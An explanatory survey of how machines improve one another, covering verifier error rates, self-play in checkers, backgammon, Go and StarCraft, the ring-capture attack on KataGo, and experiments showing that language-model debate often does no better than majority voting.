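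Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals and one in ten is right. A checker accepts 90% of the right ones, which is 90 proposals. If it also accepts 20% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 180, then one third of the 270 accepted proposals are right. If it instead accepts 2% of the wrong ones, which is 18, then about 83% of the 108 accepted proposals are right. The checker accepts right proposals equally often in both cases. Because wrong proposals are so much more common, small differences in how often it accepts them greatly change the share of accepted proposals that are right.

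The error rates of real checkers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checks used in training, cites results for a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on 500 maths problems. It also cites results for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 proposals.

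| Checker | Right proposals passed (of 100) | Wrong proposals passed (of 900) | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, passes 20% of wrong proposals | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Example, passes 2% of wrong proposals | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| Language model on maths problems | 84 | 302 | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 61 | 18 | 77% |

The stricter model rejects two fifths of the right answers but still leaves a far better collection. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, since the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted ones. If the proposer can keep producing proposals, losing some good ones only makes the process slower. The best-of-k baseline assumes a perfect checker, but *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can be perfect when the right answer depends on who is asking, as it does with many questions of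 taste.

The generation–verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. The factors of 8051 illustrate a computational gap, since they are easier to check than to find. A model with a factual gap can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. A model with an aesthetic gap can prefer writing that is better than its own.

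To see where factual gaps come from, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and fine-tuned eight models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise the correct answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Selecting among proposed answers could therefore recover some such knowledge, since a model might recognise an answer that it rarely produces. But when the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer and accepted both as correct. A model used as a checker in that state would accept outdated answers along with current ones.

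Models may not check an answer even when checking is easy. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a proposed solution to a logic puzzle made up of many small conditions. They could check it by going through the conditions, which is far easier than solving the puzzle, yet they adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the gap between solving and checking is not universal, and that models correcting their own answers without outside feedback sometimes make them worse.

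The gap also matters for lasting gains, because a model that trains on answers it selected can improve only as far as it selects well. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights could teach itself to solve logic puzzles about two or three people, but struggled with puzzles about six to eight people without the true answers. A smaller model often changed correct solutions to incorrect ones. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes improvement that slows as a model's ability to solve problems approaches its ability to check solutions. On this account, two machines could keep improving only if their checking also improved or they had an outside verifier.

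### Identical copies

Two copies of a model with the same input hold the same data, so I(Y; B | A) is zero and they have nothing to pool. Even with the same weights, they can pool information once they read different files or receive different search results, because what a copy has read is part of the data it holds.

Computation and selection can both help identical copies. Random choices make their attempts differ, so one copy may find the factors of 8051 while another gets stuck. The second copy can then confirm the factors with one multiplication. But a single copy could also make several attempts and check each one. A second copy adds speed, and it can work on the problem without the first copy's earlier mistakes in its input.

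Copies also share weaknesses. In Anchan and Sen's simple model, each copy fails with probability ε and the copies' failures have a correlation of ρ. The probability that they all fail is at least ρ × ε, however many copies try. If each copy fails 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, that minimum is 10%. A single copy that could reduce its error rate to 8% if given enough time to think would then be the better choice.

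Shared weaknesses affect checking in the same way. In the example where a third of the surviving proposals were right, a second checker with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would raise the share to 69%. A copy that made the same mistakes as the first would leave it at a third.

### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, worked out conditions under which two learners with different views of the same data can teach each other. Their example was sorting university web pages. One learner uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links that point to it. People label a few pages by hand, and both learners train on those. Each then labels the remaining pages it is most confident about, and both train on the enlarged set. The learner that uses links may learn that "my advisor" usually points to a faculty member's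 page. It labels more faculty pages this way, and from them the other learner can learn that such pages often contain the phrase "research interests".

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each view must be enough to classify every page correctly, given sufficient training. Among pages of the same kind, the words on the page must be independent of the words in the links. One learner must start at least slightly better than chance, and the other must be able to learn from labels with random errors. Blum and Mitchell proved that the learners can then reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled pages.

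This works because the two views are independent. When the link learner mislabels a page, its mistake is unrelated to the words on that page, so the page learner sees scattered errors that average out over many examples. If the two views were identical, each mistake would come with the same words every time, and the other learner would learn it as a rule. The result is consistent with the data processing inequality because the unlabelled pages are also data. From them, the learners can find which page words and link words occur together, and a few labels are then enough to identify what those groups mean.

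In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the learners started with 12 labelled pages and had to pick out the home pages of courses. After 30 rounds of labelling pages for each other, the page learner's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the link learner's from 12.4% to 11.6%. Their combined error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. These were lasting gains, measured on pages not used in training. The page learner benefited much more than its partner. Blum and Mitchell thought this might be because links contain so few words. They compared the results only with learners trained on the original 12 pages, so the experiment doesn't show how much a single learner would have gained by labelling pages for itself.

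## Why does self-play make machines stronger at games?

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays both sides of a game.
2. The rules of the game determine who won.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the program to favour the kinds of moves and positions that led to wins.
4. The adjusted program plays the next game, against an opponent that has improved as well.

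The two sides exchange only moves, and what the program learns stays in its weights. Self-play is the clearest case of machines improving each other without human teachers, since it has taken programs from random moves to a level no person can match.

### Checkers and backgammon

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel split one program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Both looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions they could reach. The score had a fixed part for being ahead in pieces and an adjustable part made of 16 weighted features, drawn from a list of 38.

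Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha changed its weights as it played. Alpha compared the score it gave a position with the score it calculated a move later, after looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha increased the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour. When Alpha won a game, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck.

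After 28 games, people who played the program called it a better-than-average player, though its learning was erratic. Samuel made the adjustments more cautious, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four. The program still had weaknesses, such as being unable to win with two kings against one in a corner. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports great improvement, but the program still couldn't outplay masters.

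Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, replaced the list of features with a neural network that estimates each side's chances in a backgammon position. The network scores every legal move and the program plays the best one, for both sides. After each move, the algorithm changes the weights w as follows:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The sum covers every move up to t, and α sets the size of the change. If White's chances rise from 60% to 70% in one move, the algorithm raises the 60% estimate a little. It also corrects earlier estimates, multiplying the correction by λ for each move further back. If λ is 0.7, a position three moves further back gets 0.7³, or 34%, of the full correction. At the end of the game,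 the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Because the network began with random weights, its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games it had learned simple tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features designed by hand. With those features added, TD-Gammon became much stronger, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

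TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had made the same risky move after certain opening rolls. The program rated a safer move higher, and tournament players switched to it.

Tesauro thought the dice helped by forcing the program into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program might keep returning to a few kinds of position and develop a terrible strategy that works only when it plays itself.

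### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

Go is a game without dice in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to play Go without using any records of human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

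For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network produces a probability for every move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the average for each move along the way. At every step, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value so far and

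U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and "total visits" is the number that have tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how widely the search explores. U therefore favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks for each move as the search tries it.

For example, suppose that c is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries A nine times and finds a slight advantage, with an average value of 0.1. A's total is now 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.28. B has no average yet, so its total is 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.30, and the tenth simulation tries B. If B's value is 0.5 in this and later simulations, the search will keep returning to it. Ignoring all other moves, B would end up with about 1,540 of the 1,600 simulations and A with about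 60.

The search has corrected the network's first choice by looking at what happens next. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 10% towards 96%, which is B's share of the simulations. It also moves the network's values towards the results of the games. Apart from a penalty that keeps the weights small, the quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, v is the predicted value, and π and p are the search's and the network's probabilities for each move. In similar positions, the next search will start with B as a favourite and can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

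Search alone improves play only while it is running, but training makes the improvement last. Silver and colleagues measured both effects on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final program scored 5,185 with search. Without search, its network scored 3,055 by playing the move it rated most probable. That is close to the 3,144 scored by AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics chips.

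In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network played 29 million games in 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had first learned from human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

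### The same method in three games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 specialised chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after less than two.

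In matches of 100 games, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It also won 60–40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better moves to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

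The researchers used the same method for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi.

### Where the gain comes from

The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, but working it out directly would take far too long. Self-play does part of that computation and stores the results in the network's weights.

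Self-play works only if something ties the program's judgements to winning. Samuel's program adjusted its scores to agree with its own later scores, but a useless scoring system can agree with itself perfectly. Samuel pointed out that the program could have scored positions by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. The fixed score for being ahead in pieces prevented this. In TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero, the final result ties the program's judgements to winning. The rules verify that result perfectly, and neither player can change it by arguing.

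A copy is also an opponent of the right strength, and it improves as the program does. The result of a game without draws carries one bit of information if both sides are equally likely to win, but only 0.08 bits on average if one side wins 99% of the time. A beginner that loses every game to a champion gets the same result whatever it tries, while a beginner that plays its own copy can find out which of its moves are slightly better.

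Finally, self-play can produce many games quickly. In its longer run, AlphaGo Zero played an average of eight games a second for 40 days. Tesauro contrasted games with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of past data to learn from.

### Hide-and-seek

An opponent can also make new skills worth learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

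Seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders built walls, so the hiders' success created the seekers' next problem. The researchers identified six such phases, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. The goal of the game stayed the same throughout, and nobody rewarded the agents for building or climbing. They learned these skills in a sequence that no one had designed, because each team had to respond to the other's progress.

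### Going in circles

A program can keep beating its previous version without getting any better. Suppose version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Version 2, trained to beat it, always plays paper. Version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version beats the one before it every time, but version 4 is identical to version 1.

In fictitious self-play, each version instead trains against a mixture of all earlier ones. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, paper averages +0.5 against an equal mix of rock and paper, scissors 0 and rock −0.5. Version 3 would therefore stay with paper. Scissors is better only when paper makes up more than two thirds of the mix. Over many versions, each move's share of the mix approaches one third, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average.

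StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies, has similar cycles, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents for it. The company's solution was a league of agents with different goals, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail:

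- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat everyone. They played themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that gave them the most trouble more often.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters periodically restarted from an agent trained on human games, which kept their strategies varied. An exploiter was useful if it found a flaw that the main agent then had to fix, even if it wasn't a good all-round player. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

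Smaller experiments tested the parts separately. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of one that also trained against past opponents. But the plain agent forgot more, and its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

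AlphaStar also depended on human knowledge. Without any human data, its rating in these experiments was only 149. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it may never practise with them long enough to discover that they are useful. Human games gave the agents a range of strategies to start from.

Vinyals and colleagues noted that their matches against people did not directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Researchers soon ran that kind of test on a superhuman Go program.

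### The blind spot in KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. An untrained adversary would have lost nearly every game, so they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

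Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Until just before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

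KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions like these. That stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained for longer on such positions. They trained another copy over nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

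| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Extra training positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The training did protect the program well against attacks it had already met, and it made new ones harder to find. One adversary beat the program produced by the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

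Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the type of network didn't remove it. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may rarely explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, but did not test this on KataGo. The newest network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how vulnerable current versions are.

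### From games to conversations

Go programs that disagree about a position can play it out and count the points, but if two language models disagree about next year's cocoa price, they have to wait a year to find out which was right. If they disagree about whether an essay is good, there may be no final score. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he observed that many economically important problems lack such rules. Mathematics and programming fall in between, because a proof checker or a test suite can take the place of the rules when language models learn by self-play.

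The incentives differ too. A Go player gains by exploiting its opponent's mistakes, so it has a reason to look for them. Models trying to agree on an answer have no such reason, and they can settle on a wrong one without either losing anything.

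## Do language models answer better after discussing a question?

Language models that discuss a question usually have only each other's text to go on. Most experiments use multi-agent debate, the procedure that three copies of a model used to agree on the answer to the cube puzzle. Despite the name, the models usually cooperate, and nobody assigns them opposing sides.

### The original experiments

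Du and colleagues used copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each copy answered alone in the first round. In every later round, it read the other copies' latest answers in full and updated its own. The copies usually agreed by the end, and when they didn't, the researchers used the most common answer.

Most of the experiments used three copies and two rounds, counting the first answers as a round. The arithmetic questions were sums such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For the biographies, the copies listed facts about computer scientists, and the score is the share of known facts that the list agreed with.

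| | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths | Exam questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 66.0% |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% | 68.3% |
| Majority vote of several copies | 69.0% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% | 73.8% |

Debate scored highest in every column, but only the first two columns include a vote. On arithmetic, debate beat the vote by almost 13 points. On grade-school maths it led by four questions out of 100, which could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of about four points. Du and colleagues left out the vote on factual tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so a vote would have been easy to take.

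Using more copies improved arithmetic further, as did more rounds of debate, up to about four rounds. Instructions that made the copies less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates still ended with every copy confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

Du and colleagues also had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 grade-school math problems. Alone, ChatGPT solved 14 and Bard solved 11, and together they solved 17. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer spends 20 minutes installing updates, and she has to restart the download from the beginning. ChatGPT left out the restart and answered 120 minutes. Bard correctly calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but then subtracted part of that time and also got the total wrong. Given Bard's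 answer, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the first attempt, 20 for the updates and 100 for the whole file, and got the correct answer, 160.

In this example, both models first gave wrong answers, then reached the right one. But the pair solved only three more problems than ChatGPT alone, and ChatGPT also got a second attempt in the debate.

### Comparisons with stronger baselines

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues compared three forms of debate with four methods without debate, using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions and trying several settings of each method. On 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate scored 64%, compared with 60% for a single agent. Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples and combines several independent answers, scored 65% and cost less. No method was best on all seven sets.

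Picking the best of many settings after seeing the scores inflates every method's results, so Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings using other question sets. With those settings, all but one of the methods beat a single agent on the medical questions, and majority voting and Medprompt scored highest. On the non-medical questions, the single agent beat every method except majority voting and one form of debate.

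That form, called Multi-Persona, has an "angel" that answers, a "devil" that disagrees and a judge that decides. On average, it made the angel's first answer worse. Smit and colleagues then told the devil to agree 90% of the time, and Multi-Persona went from the worst method on the medical exam to the best. They had chosen that setting using a subset of the exam questions, which may have raised its score. A devil that nearly always agrees also offers little criticism, so much of the improvement may have come from removing bad objections. On arithmetic questions designed to mislead, strong disagreement worked better.

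Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, for 36 comparisons per method. They compared each method, using about six calls per question, with a single call that included the words "Let's think step by step". Du and colleagues' method did significantly better than the single call in five comparisons and significantly worse in 15, with no clear difference in the other 16. None of the other four methods did significantly better in more than five.

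The results for one model, GPT-4o-mini, help to explain why earlier studies had been more favourable to debate. On the MMLU exam questions, it scored 65.3% when it answered directly and 74.7% after a debate. A single copy told to think step by step scored 80.7%, and a majority vote among such copies scored 82.1%. Debate therefore appears to add nine points if it is compared only with direct answering.

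Debate did better on some tests. On MATH, a set of harder maths problems, Du and colleagues' method scored 75.4% and the vote 74.0%. A method called AgentVerse scored 85.6% on a programming test, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. However, AgentVerse also runs the programs and evaluates the results, so its agents had that feedback as well as each other's opinions.

Zhang and colleagues then let each agent pick a model at random from a varied set, and this improved all five debate methods. A mixed group is more likely to include a model with the right answer, although different models make many of the same mistakes. But mixing models could also improve a vote, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a vote among the same models. The experiment therefore supports mixing models more clearly than it supports discussion.

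### Debate or vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that five copies of a model did better on average by voting on their first answers than by debating before they voted. They tested two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. The table gives the results for debates in which every copy read all the others' answers and revised its own twice. Each cell lists the results for one copy, debate and vote, in that order.

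| Benchmark | Qwen: one copy / debate / vote | Llama: one copy / debate / vote |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 / 76.0 / 99.0 | 73.2 / 82.0 / 89.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1 / 88.7 / 94.0 | 73.9 / 79.3 / 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 / 80.5 / 79.4 | 74.4 / 78.7 / 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 / 55.6 / 54.0 | 37.9 / 52.4 / 51.6 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8 / 80.3 / 80.3 | 62.7 / 67.7 / 69.3 |
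| Common sense | 81.5 / 85.7 / 83.0 | 67.7 / 72.7 / 78.0 |
| Judging which reply people preferred | 47.7 / 49.7 / 48.7 | 44.4 / 52.3 / 49.7 |

The vote won seven of these 14 comparisons, debate won six, and one was a tie. Debate never led by more than three points, while the vote led by 23 points in one case. Most of the vote's overall advantage comes from the two maths benchmarks. Across the other five, debate averaged 67.5% and the vote 67.6%. But the debates used 15 answers per question and the vote used five, so debate was less efficient even when the scores were tied. *iMAD* (2025) reports that debate typically uses three to five times as many tokens as a single agent.

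Longer debates did worse. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% with two revisions to 70.5% with five, and Llama's from 69.3% to 67.6%. Debate still did not beat voting when a larger model was tested on grade-school maths, where five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by voting and 94.0% after two revisions. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, did help on the medical questions, where debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%.

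Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting on grade-school maths, and Choi and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between the two studies to scoring. A program has to find the final answer in each copy's response, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers with Du and colleagues' method, debate between copies of Qwen scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the copies to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. They tested this on only one benchmark and one model, but some of debate's reported gains may have come from answers that were easier for the program to find.

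### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. They prove that in a simplified model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale. This means the belief changes at random, but its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In the model, an agent gives each possible answer a positive weight. The probability that it states an answer is, on average, that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, the agent sees every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

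Suppose that three agents each give the right answer a weight of 2 and a wrong answer a weight of 1. Each is right with probability 2/3, so on average two of the three answers are right and one is wrong. Adding these counts to an agent's weights gives 4 and 2, which leaves its belief in the right answer at 2/3. In a particular debate, the belief rises to 5/6 if all three agents are right and falls to 2/6 if all three are wrong, but its average change over many debates is zero.

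The general proof takes one line. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, S its total weight and n the number of agents it hears, including itself. If those agents' average belief is also p, it expects to hear np right answers, and its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

An even simpler process has the same property. Three agents have answered, and two are right. Each now copies the answer of an agent picked at random, possibly its own. Since each has a 2/3 chance of copying a right answer, the expected number of right answers is still two. But the actual number varies:

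- three right: 8/27, or 29.6%
- two right: 12/27, or 44.4%
- one right: 6/27, or 22.2%
- none right: 1/27, or 3.7%

A majority vote before the copying would certainly have been right. A vote afterwards is right only if at least two agents are right, which happens 74.1% of the time. If the agents keep copying until they all agree, they settle on the right answer two times in three. Discussion of this kind doesn't change the average agent's accuracy, but it removes the advantage of taking a majority vote.

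Copying can also lead a group of three to the right answer when only one agent starts with it, with a probability of one third. This doesn't make up for the cases in which copying overturns a correct majority. When three independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right at the start, copying until they agree gives the right answer 60% of the time, while an immediate majority vote gives it 64.8% of the time.

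If enough independent agents vote, the most probable answer wins, even if its probability is well below half, but this can take many agents. On a question with four options, where the right answer is ten percentage points more probable than the next, the guarantee that Choi and colleagues proved requires just over 400 agents.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound proof influences them exactly as much as a lucky guess. They can't do what one of Du and colleagues' copies did when it read a correct solution to the problem about gems and adopted its step for the rubies. Whether good reasoning persuades language models more often than bad reasoning is disputed, and the theorem shows what follows if it doesn't.

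The proof also requires each agent to have the same belief, on average, as the agents it hears. This holds if all the agents start out identical and all hear one another. It can fail if they are arranged in a line or a ring and hear only their neighbours. For agents with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues proved a similar result about the group's combined belief, if all the agents hear one another and have the same total weight.

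As evidence, they plot the copies' average accuracy over five rounds, and most of the lines are nearly flat. However, the plot starts at round 1, so it omits the copies' first answers, which they label round 0. At round 1, the Qwen copies averaged 54.0% on arithmetic, while single copies working alone scored 81.4%. If the scoring was the same, the first exchange lowered accuracy by about 27 points, whereas in a fair game the expected change would be zero. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic then fell from 49.4% at round 1 to 40.5% at round 5. On these tasks, reading other answers seems to have made the copies less accurate.

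### Abandoning right answers

Choi and colleagues tested how much debates lose when agents give up right answers by having software freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. With five rounds, Qwen's average across the seven benchmarks rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote's 77%. The copies had often found the right answer and then lost it, or could have found it if they had kept trying. But the software needed access to the right answers, which made it a perfect verifier. In a practical version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority answer. This averaged 76% with two rounds, slightly below the vote.

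Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, examined how individual agents change their answers. The agents solved logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who can do either. Three models, usually of different strengths, first solved a puzzle separately. They then discussed one character at a time, and each model could revise its answer for that character. A majority vote on each character decided the final solution, and a supervising model broke ties.

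These debates produced some of the largest gains in the literature. On puzzles with four characters, the group's solution was completely right 17.3% of the time before the debate and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The starting figures exaggerate the effect, because the vote before the debate did worse than the average individual agent. The vote may have combined roles from solutions that contradicted each other. But the individual agents also improved, from an average of 35.3% on the smaller puzzles to 77.1%. The experiment did not include an agent that worked through the same puzzle again alone, character by character.

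Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in 3.6%. These recoveries still raised final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

The 3.6% measures how rarely agents corrected a mistake they all shared from the start. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) instead takes it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments to conform. Wu and colleagues found that an agent alone in its view was more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

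They also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to rate the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time. Agents that didn't were right less than 55% of the time in most cases. This is evidence that reasons can matter in a debate, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale theorem. But weak models, which needed good arguments more, were worse at following them than strong models.

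### Diluting an expert's view

Even a model that stays right may fail to convince its team. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models exercises that psychologists had used with people. In one, the team ranks 15 items by their survival value to a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon. The team's error is how far its ranking is from NASA's. One model, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's own. When the researchers told everyone who the expert was, it was 82% larger. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

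In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater would be of little use, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. A teammate agreed that these points were valid, then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Teams that made more such compromises did worse, and teams of eight did worse than teams of four or two. Compromising also gave teams some protection against bad advice. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking, that member did little damage.

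These exercises used two fairly weak models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also assembled teams with stronger members, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here discussion did better than a vote on all five:

| Method | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote after separate reasoning | 55.0% |
| Team discussion | 60.8% |
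| Best single model | 63.8% |
| Team discussion, told who is best on each question | 68.0% |
| Perfect choice among the members' answers | 73.9% |

The models differed widely in ability, and a vote counts the weakest as much as the strongest. Discussion gives a strong model a chance to persuade the others, which could explain the six-point lead. But anyone who knew which model was best could have scored higher by asking it alone.

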